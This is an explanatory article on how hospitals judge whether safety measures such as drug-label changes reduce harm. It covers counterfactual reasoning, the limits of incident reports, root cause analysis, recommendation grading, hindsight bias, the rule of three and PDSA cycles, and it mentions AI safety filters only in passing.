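# How organisations find out whether safety measures reduce harm: informal review and formal study in healthcare and AI development

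## What it means to say that a safety measure worked

A safety measure is any change an organisation makes to reduce harm. A hospital might introduce a checklist, an alarm, a staffing rule or a training method, and an AI developer might add a filter that blocks dangerous requests. The organisation later has to decide whether the measure reduced harm, and so whether to keep it, drop it or recommend it to others. Healthcare has the longest record of trying to answer that question.

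Suppose a nurse on a surgical ward gives a patient a concentrated drug from a vial that looks almost the same as the vial of the dilute one, and the patient nearly dies. After the hospital investigates, the pharmacy puts a coloured band on the labels of all concentrated drugs. A year later, a committee meets to decide whether the change worked. Nobody has picked up the wrong vial and injured a patient since, but staff reported 60 medication incidents of all kinds in the year after the change, against 40 in the year before. Most of the committee would like to call the labels a success, but one member asks how anyone would know whether they had worked.

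### The comparison behind the claim

Saying that the new labels reduced harm means that less harm occurred in the year the hospital used them than would have occurred that year with the old labels and everything else the same. What would have happened over the same period without the measure is called the counterfactual. The effect of the labels is the difference between what happened and the counterfactual. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so the committee has to estimate it or guess it.

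A year without a repeat may be weak evidence that the new labels worked. Suppose that errors this serious happen in the hospital once every two years on average, independently of one another. Even with the old labels, the chance of a year with none is then e^(−0.5), or about 61 per cent, so the committee would probably have had its clean year anyway. The chance of six clean years in a row is only 5 per cent, but by then the hospital would also have changed much of its staff and many of its drugs. *Assessing the Evidence for Context-Sensitive Effectiveness and Safety of Patient Safety Practices* (Shekelle, Pronovost and colleagues, 2010), written for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), lists very rare events among the reasons why controlled trials of safety measures are often impossible.

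The committee might settle the matter by informal review, in which people who know the case discuss the measure and judge it without a planned comparison. The nurses explain that the bands are easy to notice, and the pharmacist remembers two occasions when a band stopped someone from making an error. A formal study judges the measure by a comparison planned in advance, with defined outcomes and a stated analysis. To run one, the hospital would have had to decide, before it changed the labels, which errors to count, over which months, and against which other wards or hospitals to compare them.

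Much of what hospitals do lies between informal review and formal study. A committee that compares incident figures from the year before a measure was introduced and the year after has gone beyond discussion, but if it chose the figures after seeing them, its work is still far from a formal study. Formal study is not always better, because a carefully planned comparison can count the wrong thing. People on the ward may also know something that isn't in any dataset, for instance that the pharmacy ran out of coloured labels in March and used the old ones for six weeks.

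### What to count

An outcome measure is a count or rate of the harm itself, such as the number of patients injured by a wrong drug per 1,000 admissions. A process measure tracks how often staff carried out the intended steps, in this case the share of concentrated vials on the ward that carry the band. Organisations also count activity, such as labels printed or nurses trained, but these counts do not show whether anyone works differently or whether patients are safer.

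It helps to measure both process and outcome, because either can improve without the other. Every vial may carry its band while nurses go on picking up the wrong one, because the drug cupboard is dark or the same colour means something else on another product. Or injuries may fall in a year when hardly any vials carried the band, in which case the labels are an unlikely cause. *An epistemology of patient safety research*, by Taylor, Hofer and colleagues, discusses four kinds of end point for safety studies, including patient outcomes and fidelity (how closely staff keep to the measure as its designers intended). RAND, the research organisation that evaluated the US national patient safety initiative, also treated the adoption of safe practices separately from trends in patient outcomes in its 2009 report, *Assessing Patient Safety Practices and Outcomes in the U.S. Health Care System*.

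Process measures are practical because serious harm is rare. A ward may handle thousands of vials a month and see one serious error in two years, so it could detect a change in practice long before a change in harm. But a process measure can replace an outcome measure only where other evidence already connects the step with the harm. The committee has no such evidence for the coloured bands.

"Harm" also needs a definition. The Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* (2000) defines an error as the failure of a planned action to go as intended, or the use of a wrong plan, and an adverse event as an injury that results from medical care and not from the patient's illness. Many errors injure nobody, and some adverse events involve no error. For example, a patient who dies of pneumonia after an operation has suffered an adverse event, but it was preventable only if an error such as poor hand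 washing led to the infection. Two committees can therefore reach different verdicts on the same ward if one counts errors and the other counts injuries.

The count should also include any harm the measure itself causes. Shekelle and colleagues compare safety measures with medicines, whose side effects someone must anticipate and look for. For instance, a coloured band could cover the expiry date.

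### How hospitals count harm

Hospitals mostly count harm in three ways. In voluntary incident reporting, staff fill in a form when they see something go wrong. In record review, trained reviewers read a sample of patients' records for signs of injury. Hospitals can also use a computer to search routine data, the diagnosis and billing codes they already produce, for codes that suggest a complication.

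Record review, standard indicators drawn from routine data, and voluntary reports give very different totals for adverse events. Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, applied all three methods to the same 795 patients, who were admitted to three large US hospitals in October 2004. For the record review, nurses and pharmacists searched each record for "triggers", clues such as an abnormal laboratory result or a dose of an antidote, and followed up each one. Physicians then checked their findings. Of the 393 adverse events detected, record review found 354, the indicators found 35, and voluntary reports found 4.

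Five of the ten authors held posts at the institute that developed the trigger method, and they chose hospitals with unusually strong safety programmes, so the exact ratios may not hold elsewhere, though the ranking probably does. According to Sharek (2012), in *The Emergence of the Trigger Tool as the Premier Measurement Strategy*, incident reports pick up between 2 and 8 per cent of adverse events in hospitals. He notes that reporting takes time, that doctors do it far less than nurses, and that staff often expect punishment.

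Record review can find only the harm that someone wrote down, and reviewers do not always agree. *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* summarises a systematic review in which the average agreement between reviewers was 0.65 on Cohen's kappa, a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. A hospital's measured harm rate may therefore change from one year to the next because its reviewers changed. The work is also slow. According to Sharek, the recommended sample is 20 records a month, at 20 minutes each. That gives 240 records a year, which is enough to follow common injuries over time but nearly useless for tracking injuries from the wrong vial. If a wrong vial injures one patient in 5,000, the chance that the sample contains even one such patient is about 5 per cent.

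Routine data are cheap and allow comparison between hospitals, but they depend on how clerks code each stay. Classen and colleagues point out that death rates, which many hospitals also track, are too crude for judging a single safety measure because they reflect only the most extreme events.

The committee cannot tell from the reports alone whether the rise from 40 to 60 means that the ward became safer or more dangerous. The number of reports is the number of incidents multiplied by the share that staff report. If 1,000 incidents took place in the first year and staff reported 4 per cent of them, the hospital received 40 reports. If incidents then fell to 750 while the share doubled to 8 per cent, it received 60 reports even though there were fewer incidents. With other shares, the same 60 reports would mean that the ward had become more dangerous.

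In 2009 and 2010, Dutch inspectors visited 93 nursing homes and homes for older people to check how safely staff handled medicines, and in 2011 they returned to those where they had found risks. *Understanding the impact of supervision on reducing medication risks* (Vermeulen, Kleefstra and colleagues, 2017) looked at ten of the homes. The inspectors had marked 52 of 115 items as a risk in 2010, and marked 20 in 2011. Yet the homes' own figures for medication incidents showed what the inspectorate called an alarming increase between 2009 and 2010. In interviews, managers, nurses and pharmacists attributed much of the rise to a greater willingness to report, because employees no longer feared punishment and had a clearer idea of what to report. This is plausible, but the inspectorate's own staff led the study, and the rise in reports came before most of the improvement that the inspectors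 recorded. The inspectors' items were also process measures, such as storage and training, and neither these nor the incident figures counted the residents who came to harm.

Larger datasets also suggest that the number of incident reports is a poor measure of safety. Staff in English acute hospitals sent 66,931 reports to the national system between 2003 and 2005, and 1,093,091 in 2013 alone, but care almost certainly did not become sixteen times as dangerous. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) found no association between a hospital's reporting rate and its death rate, and advises against using reporting rates to judge safety. It did find more reports where staff felt that their hospital encouraged reporting, and fewer where staff believed that it punished the people involved. These correlations were weak (0.26 and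 −0.18), but they are a reason to doubt that either a rise or a fall in reports reflects a change in safety.

In the United States, the health department's Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG) has identified injuries by reviewing patient records and traced them back to the hospitals where they happened. In 2012, it found that hospitals had failed to capture 86 per cent of such events in their own systems. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025) put the figure at 49 per cent, with another 16 per cent unclear, as Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reported. In nearly half of the missed cases, staff had not regarded the event as harm. The underlying rate of harm had hardly changed. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* puts it at 27 per cent of hospitalised patients on Medicare (the public insurance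 scheme that mainly serves older Americans) in October 2008, and a quarter in October 2018. If the surveys are comparable, hospitals that judged themselves by their own records would have concluded that harm had more than doubled when it had stayed about level.

Incident reports are still useful because people who saw an event, even a near miss that left no trace in any patient's record, can describe how it happened. *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* (2025) treats these descriptions as the main reason to collect reports. The committee could use its 60 reports to learn where the next wrong vial is likely to come from, but to find out whether harm fell, it needs a count that does not depend on how willing staff are to report.

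### Other causes, and other hospitals

Even if the committee had such a count and it showed a real fall in injuries, the labels might not have caused it. The pharmacy might have begun to deliver ready-filled syringes in the same month, the ward might have stopped admitting its sickest patients, or everyone who had watched a patient nearly die might have taken more care for a while. Confounding occurs when something else that affects harm changes together with the measure, so that their effects are mixed. It can also make a useful measure look useless, for example if sicker patients arrive just after the labels are introduced.

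Ten times as many records from the same ward would give the committee a more precise figure for the joint effect of labels and syringes, but would not separate the two effects. For that, the committee needs to find out what happened where the syringes were introduced without the labels. The timing of the change can also mislead, since hospitals tend to act after an unusually bad spell, which tends to be followed by an ordinary one whatever they do (regression to the mean). Shekelle and colleagues discourage evaluators from drawing any conclusion about cause and effect from one measurement before a change and one after it.

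If the committee did manage to rule all this out, it would have established a local claim: the labels worked here. Whether they will work elsewhere is a separate, general claim. Researchers speak of internal validity for the first and external validity for the second. A hospital with brighter drug cupboards, a different supplier or a barcode scanner at every bed might gain nothing from coloured bands. Shekelle and colleagues, with a panel of 22 experts, settled on four features of a hospital that matter most here:

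- its structure, such as size and finances;
- outside pressures, such as regulation and payment;
- safety culture, teamwork and leadership on the unit;
- the training and management support that come with the measure.

They concede that there is little empirical evidence for such recommendations. They also observe that measures with the same name can differ considerably between hospitals, so a second hospital may not be testing the same thing.

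How much proof is needed depends on who is deciding. The committee needs only the local claim to keep its labels, but a regulator who wants every hospital in the country to adopt them needs the general claim. Shekelle and colleagues urge regulators to be reluctant to impose a practice whose success seems to depend heavily on local conditions.

### How the question of proof arose

Patient safety became a public cause in the United States on 29 November 1999, when the National Academies announced the findings of *To Err Is Human*. The Institute of Medicine estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 people a year in US hospitals. It extrapolated from two studies of patient records, one from Colorado and Utah and one from New York, to the 33.6 million admissions of 1997, and critics have disputed the result ever since. It also called for errors to be cut by at least 50 per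 cent within five years. Congress funded a national safety initiative under AHRQ, and accreditation bodies, insurers and hospitals started their own programmes. Many of these moved faster than the research. *Large-scale mixed-methods evaluation of safety programmes and interventions* (Martin, O'Hara and Waring, 2021) describes piecemeal projects with little theory behind them and no good evaluation. When AHRQ commissioned a review of 79 safety practices, the reviewers found little evidence that they worked, and a dispute began in 2002 over how much proof such practices need. *What is the NHS Safety Thermometer?* describes a similar experience in England, where a decade of national programmes brought little measurable improvement in hospital safety except in certain infections. It attributes part of the difficulty to measurement methods that are poor at detecting change over time.

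A hospital can bring several kinds of evidence to the question, and each suits a different part of it.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer | In the case of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion in investigations, case conferences and debriefs | What do the people who know the case think went wrong, and what might prevent a repeat? | Why did the nurse pick up that vial? |
| The organisation's own figures before and after | Did the rate of harm change here, and when? | Did injuries fall after the bands appeared? |
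| Comparison with hospitals that did not make the change | Did harm fall by more than it did elsewhere over the same period? | Did hospitals with the old labels improve just as much? |
| Randomised trials, which assign the measure by chance | Did the measure itself cause the difference, on average, in the places that took part? | Do wards that receive the bands by lot injure fewer patients? |
| Observation of how staff use the measure | Did staff use it as intended, and why did results differ between places? | Do nurses look at the band when they are in a hurry? |

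## Judging by discussion in investigations, case conferences and debriefs

The investigation that led to the coloured bands would most likely have been a root cause analysis (RCA), a structured investigation of one incident that ends in recommendations. The method comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, brought it into healthcare in 1996, according to *Team experiences of the root cause analysis process after a sentinel event* (2023). Hospitals also discuss harm in case conferences and debriefs, which take less time and produce less documentation.

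### From incident to closure

An RCA starts when someone reports an incident and a manager judges it serious enough to investigate. Some health systems don't leave this decision to managers for certain events. Hong Kong's Hospital Authority, which runs all 43 of the city's public hospitals and institutes, requires an RCA for every event on a fixed list, which includes surgery on the wrong patient and medication errors that could have killed someone (Kwok, Mah and Pang, 2020, *Our first review*).

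The hospital then appoints a team. *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation* (Lea, Lawton and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 11 studies of hospitals' internal investigations. In the four studies that described the teams, they had two to eight members, including doctors, nurses and managers. The team reads the patient's record, interviews the staff and reconstructs the order of events. Four of the studies gave total times for this work, ranging from 3 to 90 hours.

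Next, the team looks for causes. *Quality review of an adverse incident reporting system and root cause analysis* (2012) lists three questions: what happened, how, and why. A common technique is to keep asking why. Suppose the nurse on the surgical ward injected the wrong drug because she picked up the wrong vial. She confused the vials because they looked alike, and they looked alike because the pharmacy had changed supplier. It had changed supplier because the purchasing department compared prices and ignored labels. If the team stops at the first answer, it will probably recommend training for nurses, but if it reaches the last, it may recommend that a pharmacist check the packaging before the hospital buys a drug.

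The method doesn't specify how far back to trace causes, and many teams stop at those closest to the patient's care. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* examined 300 investigations from 56 Australian health services and found that 47 per cent of the contributing factors concerned the people involved. In Hong Kong, the most common root cause was that staff had not followed a policy or guideline (152 of 504). Many of these reports described forgetting a step as a violation.

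The literature defines a root cause as the element that, if corrected, would prevent similar incidents, so a team that names a root cause is making a prediction. If it names the supplier's label, it is claiming that a different label would have prevented the error, and it usually reaches that claim by reasoning about one case.

The team then writes its recommendations. None of the 11 studies described a tool or method for getting from causes to recommendations, so it is unclear how teams do this. The team submits a report, within eight weeks in Hong Kong, and someone tracks the recommendations until they are complete. Representatives of the Hong Kong hospitals meet the Authority's head office every six months to review progress. For the labels, "complete" would mean that the pharmacy had bought the bands and put them on the vials, so the hospital could close the case without having counted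 injuries.

### After the case is closed

An organisation could check the effect of a recommendation some months after closure, but few seem to do so. For *Investigating the investigations*, Brunton and Lawn (2026) interviewed 15 senior leaders in Australian public healthcare. The leaders said that, among other weaknesses, nobody monitored whether recommendations worked and the same types of incident recurred. *Decades of failure to prevent harm to patients* (2025) surveyed health staff and found that the vast majority disagreed that recommendations were reliably implemented or led to real improvements. Both studies collected opinions, which could be too pessimistic, just as a committee could be too optimistic about its own labels.

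National bodies have the same problem. In England, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) investigates risks to patients across the National Health Service (NHS). *Recommendations but no action* (2024), which HSSIB published with other national bodies, concluded that most organisations that issue recommendations do not check whether anyone has acted on them. National inquiries, coroners and HSSIB require a written response, but usually nobody tracks what happens after it arrives. The organisations often do not know how their recommendations affected patients. The report is based on workshops and discussions, so it gives no rates. But many participants were describing their own practice and had little reason to make it look worse than it was.

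Hospitals in England also receive far more recommendations than they can carry out. One NHS register for maternity and newborn care holds 708. Macrae (2025) calls this the abundance problem in *Why safety recommendations don’t (always) work* and describes seven others. For example, investigators may base a recommendation on a superficial analysis, or prescribe a solution so firmly that the recipients stop looking for a better one. Recipients may also follow an instruction just to show compliance, without reducing the risk. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, which once issued hundreds of direct instructions, now describes the risk and the result it wants, and lets the recipient choose the solution.

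Macrae recommends that someone be clearly responsible for monitoring both the action and the improvement. As a practical first step, HSSIB suggests writing the measure of success into the recommendation. On the surgical ward, it could have read: "Put a band on every concentrated vial, and count how often the second nurse finds the wrong vial at the bedside check." The hospital would then have had to start counting before it introduced the bands, to have a figure for comparison.

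### Grading recommendations by type

Reviewers who have no results have often graded recommendations by type. The action hierarchy of the US Department of Veterans Affairs ranks them as strong, medium or weak, according to how much they depend on people's memory and attention. A connector that does not fit the wrong tube ranks above a training session because it works even when the nurse is exhausted or has forgotten the training.

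Lea and colleagues extracted 4,579 recommendations from ten of their 11 studies and sorted them by this scale. They classed 223 as strong, or 6.8 per cent of the 3,262 that fitted the scale and 4.9 per cent of the total. More than a quarter of all recommendations (1,257) were for training. Another 656 were too vague to classify, including 280 to "provide counseling". Kwok and colleagues found an even smaller share of strong recommendations when they graded the 760 from all 214 RCAs of listed events in Hong Kong's public hospitals between October 2016 and September 2018.

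| Grade | Examples | Lea and colleagues (4,579) | Kwok and colleagues (760) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Standard equipment, changes to the building, a simpler process | 223 (4.9%) | 18 (2%) |
| Medium | Checklists, software changes, more staff, revision of a policy | 919 (20.1%) | 116 (15%) |
| Weak | Training, a new policy, warnings, double checks | 2,120 (46.3%) | 626 (82%) |
| Not graded | Vague wording, unspecified changes of routine, further study | 1,317 (28.8%) | none |

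The two sets overlap, because the 4,579 include those from Hong Kong. The Hong Kong reviewers classed proposals for further study as weak, while Lea and colleagues left them outside the hierarchy.

The Hong Kong reviewers often saw panels blame a lapse by a member of staff and then recommend re-education. In one RCA, about a wrong dose of the antibiotic gentamicin, the panel blamed unclear verbal communication between a nurse, a dispenser and a pharmacist. It recommended that staff share the incident at a training forum and a nurses' meeting, but it did not explain what had been unclear, so a colleague who attended both would still not have known what to do differently.

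These reviews show what hospitals recommend, but not how well the recommendations work. Kwok and colleagues present their paper as an evaluation of effectiveness, but acknowledge that they studied only the strength of recommendations, not their progress or outcomes. Lea and colleagues point out that such hierarchies of strength mostly originated outside healthcare and have minimal empirical evidence behind them in hospitals.

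Some of the boundaries are also hard to defend. A new policy counts as weak, but a revision of an existing policy counts as medium. The same coloured bands would be weak if a reviewer saw them as warning labels, and medium if the reviewer saw them as a way to eliminate look-alike vials. The hierarchy helps a team choose between proposals, because it prompts the team to consider a stronger measure than another training session, but it does not help the committee decide a year later whether the labels reduced harm.

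### England's change of method

England has tried to improve its investigations by changing the rules. According to *Closing investigations* (2025), the NHS published its first national policy on how hospitals should manage and investigate serious incidents, the Serious Incident Framework, in 2010. The framework required an investigation of every incident that met its definition. In August 2022, the NHS introduced a replacement, the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF), which became mandatory for all NHS trusts (the organisations that run its hospitals) from autumn 2023. *The Patient Safety Incident Response 5 Years On* (Couto and Welch, 2026) reports a general consensus that the old framework had not actively encouraged learning or improvement.

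Under PSIRF, trusts should involve patients, families and staff with compassion, and match the size of the response to what they can learn from the incident. The framework promotes a systems-based approach, in which investigators examine how people, tasks, equipment, surroundings and the organisation affect one another. Trusts must still investigate "never events", such as an operation on the wrong part of the body, and deaths probably caused by problems in care. For most other incidents, they can choose a shorter form of review.

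It is uncertain whether the new approach leads to better recommendations. *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking* (Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) compared seven RCA reports, drawn at random from the 28 that one mental health trust in England completed in a year under the old framework, with all seven systems-based reports from a year under the new one. The average quality score rose from 1.09 to 1.73 on a scale from 0 to 2, with the largest gain for involving the people affected. But the scale measures how well a report meets the new framework's aims, so part of the gain may only mean that the investigators followed their new instructions.

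The recommendations did not become noticeably stronger. Challinor and colleagues used a different scale, whose lowest level covers training, policies and other attempts to make people act more safely. They put 82 per cent of the RCA recommendations and 89 per cent of the systems-based ones at this level. With only 14 reports from one trust, the difference may easily be due to chance. The incidents also differed, as all seven systems-based reports concerned non-accidental deaths or homicides, whereas the RCA reports included a medication error and a case of aggression. The number of recommendations rose from 57 to about 135, which may add to the overload that Macrae describes.

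HSSIB's *Investigating under the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF)* (2025) is wider in scope but less direct, drawing on interviews with 18 of HSSIB's own educators and investigators and nobody from the trusts. The interviewees had heard that staff liked the move away from blame, but that many lacked the time and training to do the work well. Of the 21,952 people who had enrolled on HSSIB's introductory course, 6,598 had completed all its modules.

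Oversight by the regional boards was patchy, and trusts differed in how they monitored actions from shorter reviews. Some staff reported that they included only findings that their organisation would accept and could fix quickly. These second-hand accounts suggest what can go wrong but don't show how often it does. In mid-2025, nearly two years after the framework became mandatory, researchers in a separate study were still assessing its effects across the NHS.

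### Case conferences and debriefs

Hospitals discuss many cases without a formal investigation. In a morbidity and mortality conference, the clinicians of a department meet regularly to review patients who died or suffered complications. One of them presents the case, the others question the decisions, and they agree what to do differently. They know the work well and can start making the changes the next morning. But unless someone puts an old case back on the agenda, the department does not find out whether the changes made any difference.

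In an after-action review, a form of debrief with roots in the US Army, the people involved compare what they expected to happen with what happened, then discuss why the two differed and what to change next time. According to the people HSSIB interviewed, these reviews have become the main response in England to incidents that trusts would previously have investigated, partly because staff see them as quicker and less onerous.

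Debriefs have stronger experimental support than RCA. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined 46 samples with 2,136 participants and found that debriefs improved performance by about 25 per cent over a control group, an effect of 0.67 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average participant who debriefed did better than about three quarters of those who did not. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* (Keiser and Arthur, 2021) combined 61 studies and found an effect of 0.79 standard deviations.

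Both analyses measure performance, such as how well a team carries out a task after training, not harm to patients. They show that people tend to perform better after discussing their own work, but they do not test whether discussion leads people to judge a safety measure correctly, as the committee is trying to do. A surgical team could coordinate better because of its debriefs and still be wrong to credit the coloured bands with a year free of errors.

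### When the incident does not happen again

A committee that wants to look beyond completed actions will probably ask whether the incident has happened again. Eight of the 11 studies that Lea and colleagues reviewed described recommendations as meant to prevent a repeat, but none reported full figures on repeats. One study, at a US academic medical centre, noted that similar incidents kept occurring despite several investigations. *Grading recommendations for enhanced patient safety in sentinel event analysis* (2024) cites a survey in which most of the responsible executives at Dutch hospitals confirmed that serious events recurred.

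If an error was already rare, the absence of a repeat is hard to interpret. The hospital averaged one serious error every two years, so even with the old labels it had a 61 per cent chance of a year without one. If the new labels halved the rate, that chance would be e^(−0.25), or 78 per cent. A year without a serious error is therefore only about 1.3 times as likely with labels that halve the rate as with labels that do nothing.

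A clean year would be certain with perfect labels, but that makes it only about 1.65 times as likely as it would be with useless ones. If a committee member starts out thinking that the labels are either perfect or useless, with equal probability, a clean year should raise her probability that they are perfect from 50 to about 62 per cent. Another error would rule out perfect labels, but it would not show that the labels were useless. Labels that halved the error rate would still leave a 22 per cent chance of at least one error within the year.

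The rule of three gives a quick estimate of how high the risk of an error could be when none has occurred. If each of n independent uses of a drug carries the same probability p of a serious error, the probability of no error in all n uses is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95 per cent limit is the value of p that makes this probability 5 per cent, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. When n is large, the limit is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

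If the nurses gave 600 injections from concentrated vials during the year and made no serious error, the upper limit is 3/600, or one error in 200 injections. The old rate, one error every two years, was one in 1,200 injections. A year without a serious error is therefore compatible with an error rate six times the old one.

The same rule applies to time. If no error occurs in T years, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/T a year. The committee would need six years without an error to bring that limit down to the old rate of 0.5 a year, and 12 to bring it down to half the old rate. Including more hospitals would shorten the wait. If 40 hospitals with the same error rate all introduced the labels, and the labels made no difference, the hospitals would average 20 serious errors a year between them. A year with none would be very unlikely to be luck, although something other than the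 labels might be the reason.

All this assumes that the hospital notices a repeat. Staff report only a small share of adverse events, so an error that caused no serious injury could easily go unrecorded. The committee also has to decide what counts as a repeat. If it counts only errors with the same drug on the same ward, it will almost certainly find no repeats in a year. If it counts every mix-up between two drugs, it will have more events to learn from, but the bands could not have prevented many of them.

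### Judging with the ending in mind

Investigators already know the outcome of the case they are reviewing, which makes them prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this bias in 1975 with accounts of little-known historical events. People who had read how an event ended judged that ending more likely than people who had not, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know. On the surgical ward, the similar vials look like an obvious hazard after the injury, although nurses may have used them safely hundreds of times. The investigators may then overestimate the chance that a coloured band would have prevented the injury.

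Outcome bias is the related tendency to judge a decision by how things turned out and give too little weight to what the person knew at the time. Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025), in *Investigators are human too*, tested for it in 212 people, including members of the public, healthcare staff and 41 patient safety experts. Each participant read about three fictional incidents and the findings of an investigation into each. The researchers kept the events and findings the same but varied whether the patient suffered little or no harm, suffered severe harm or died.

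When the patient died, participants held staff slightly more responsible than when the patient suffered little or no harm (3.25 against 2.99 on a five-point scale). They also thought it more important to investigate (4.73 against 4.09). They chose 67 punitive recommendations after a death and 42 after little or no harm, even though the same mistakes had led to both. Ten experts chose a punitive recommendation after a death and six after little or no harm, so expertise did not remove the effect. The experiment recruited participants through social media and had them judge invented cases alone, so it does not show how large the bias is in a real investigation, where colleagues can challenge one another. Outcome bias could also affect the committee's later decision about the labels, because members may judge the same bands more harshly after one more injury than after a quiet year.

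The people who judge a measure also often have an interest in the answer. One study in the 2023 review by Lea and colleagues covered intensive care at 47 US hospitals for veterans. Local managers rated the effect of 277 actions their hospitals had carried out, and judged 84 per cent of them "better" or "much better" and none of them "worse". These ratings may be sincere, and some may be correct, but a manager who has spent money and staff time on a measure will find it hard to report that it failed. The ratings also do not show what would have happened without the measures. Lea and colleagues cite research suggesting that hospitals sometimes use an incident to support improvement work already under way.

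### What people who know the case can find

Discussion is still necessary for learning how harm happens. A trial compares only the outcomes its designers thought to count, so it can miss hazards that nobody has foreseen. Other hazards are too rare to study in a trial. The Hong Kong hospitals recorded two cases in two years in which an infant was abducted or went home with the wrong family. A hospital could not run a trial to learn how to prevent a third, but it could ask the midwives how they check an infant's identity and where the check broke down.

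A single case can establish a mechanism beyond reasonable doubt if someone can test it directly. Staff at a US children's hospital investigated an incident in which liquid feed had entered a line into a large vein instead of a tube into the stomach. Suppose investigators at such a hospital find that the feeding tube fits the connector on the line. They can confirm this in a minute by trying it. If the hospital then buys tubes that do not fit, they can confirm that the same way, and they have good reason to expect fewer such errors before they have any figures. They would still need to find out whether nurses have started using adaptors that make the tubes fit again.

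Staff can also notice side effects that nobody planned to measure. A nurse might mention that she now checks only the colour of the band and no longer reads the drug name. Her remark would worry the committee more than a rise in incident reports, because it describes a new way to pick up the wrong vial. Lea and colleagues found little sign that hospitals considered whether their own recommendations could cause harm, so it would be worth asking staff directly about such effects.

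The pharmacist's memory of two occasions when a band stopped an error is evidence of this kind. If the memory is accurate, the bands can work as the hospital intended. But nurses probably caught some errors with the old labels too, and had no reason to remember them. Someone would have to count the errors caught with the bands and with the old labels to find out whether the bands stop more.

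## Judging by an organisation's own figures before and after

A committee that distrusts its members' memories can compare the hospital's own figures for harm before and after a change. Most published evaluations of safety measures do no more than this. *Evaluating Interventions to Make Healthcare Safer* (Benning, 2011) classified 245 studies of safety and quality measures in hospitals, published between 2005 and early 2011. Of these, 175 had no concurrent controls, meaning that they made no comparison with people or places without the measure over the same period. They included 129 of the 154 studies at a single centre and 46 of the 91 at several centres. Only 21 of the 175 analysed a series of measurements over time. Benning sorted the studies alone and read only the abstracts of 52, so some may be in the wrong group, but probably too few to change the overall pattern.

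### The plan-do-study-act cycle

Hospital teams that work with their own figures often use the plan-do-study-act (PDSA) cycle, which Walter Shewhart and W. Edwards Deming developed for manufacturing. The team first chooses a change, predicts its effect and decides who will collect which data (plan). It then tries the change on a small scale (do) and compares the result with the prediction (study). Finally, it adopts, adapts or abandons the change and plans the next cycle (act).

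To test the coloured bands, the pharmacist might start with ten vials and two nurses on one shift, and predict that neither nurse will reach for the wrong vial. Neither does, but one points out that the band covers the expiry date, so the hospital has found a fault after labelling only ten vials. In the second cycle, the pharmacist moves the band and tries it on the whole ward for a week. Small tests like these are a good way to make a measure usable, but they can't show whether it reduces an error that happens once every two years.

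Three reviews checked how closely teams follow the plan–do–study–act method. *Systematic review of the application of the plan–do–study–act method to improve quality* (Taylor, McNicholas and colleagues, 2013) found 73 published articles, of which 47 gave enough detail for a full assessment. *Can quality improvement improve the quality of care?* (Knudsen, Laursen and colleagues, 2019) found 120 projects published in 2015 and 2016, and could assess 72 in full. *Evolving quality improvement support strategies to improve Plan–Do–Study–Act cycle fidelity* (McNicholas, Lennox and colleagues, 2019) examined 421 cycles that 39 teams in north-west London had recorded as they worked.

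| Feature of the method | Taylor and colleagues (47 articles) | Knudsen and colleagues (72 projects) | McNicholas and colleagues (421 cycles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lessons from one cycle fed into the next | 14 (30%) | 57 (79%) | 163 of 299 fully documented cycles (55%) |
| The team stated a prediction | 4 (9%) | not among the criteria | 36 of 294 cycles that tested or collected something (12%) |
| The team used regular figures over time | 7 (15%) | 48 (67%) | 29 of 64 linked series (45%) |

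The later projects look better partly because they were judged by an easier standard for regular data. Knudsen and colleagues accepted three measurements at regular intervals, whereas Taylor and colleagues looked for figures at least once a month. Even so, only three of the 72 projects had all four features that Knudsen and colleagues looked for: linked cycles, regular data, small-scale tests and a stated reason why the change should work.

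Of the 120 projects, 118 reported an improvement, but only 32 of these had set a numerical target and reached it. Another 18 had missed their target, and the other 68 had set none, so almost any favourable change could count as success. The 98 per cent success rate is hard to trust, because teams whose figures did not improve have less reason to write an article, and journals may be less willing to publish it.

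The London records avoid that problem because they include cycles that nobody meant to publish. Only seven of the 421 cycles met every criterion, and all seven came from the last of three rounds of projects. By then the programme had changed its training and was giving teams more practical help. The share of cycles with a stated prediction rose from none in the first round to 17.5 per cent in the last. One of the support staff recalled assuming at first that people would use the method once someone had taught it to them.

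A team can skip half the steps and still make its patients safer. But if it hasn't made a prediction, it can choose afterwards which figure to count as the result, and it needs regular measurements to tell whether the improvement began before the change.

### Separating chance from a signal

A run chart shows the figures in time order, with a horizontal line at their median. Safer Care Victoria (2024), a government agency in Australia, gives two rules for reading one. A "shift" is six or more consecutive points on the same side of the line, ignoring any that fall exactly on it. A "trend" is five or more consecutive points that all rise or all fall. Either pattern suggests that something other than chance affected the figures. The rules derive from statistical process control, a set of methods for monitoring production in factories. *The run chart*, by Perla, Provost and Murray, sets out a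 standard version for healthcare.

The rules produce a fair number of false alarms. If nothing has changed, each month is equally likely to fall above or below the line, so the chance that any particular six months all fall on the same side is 2 × (1/2)^6, or about 3 per cent. But a longer chart has more places where such a run could start. With 12 independent monthly points, the chance of at least one shift is about 12 per cent, and with 24 points it is about 29 per cent. A team looking back over two years of figures will often find a shift somewhere, and may well remember something it did around that time.

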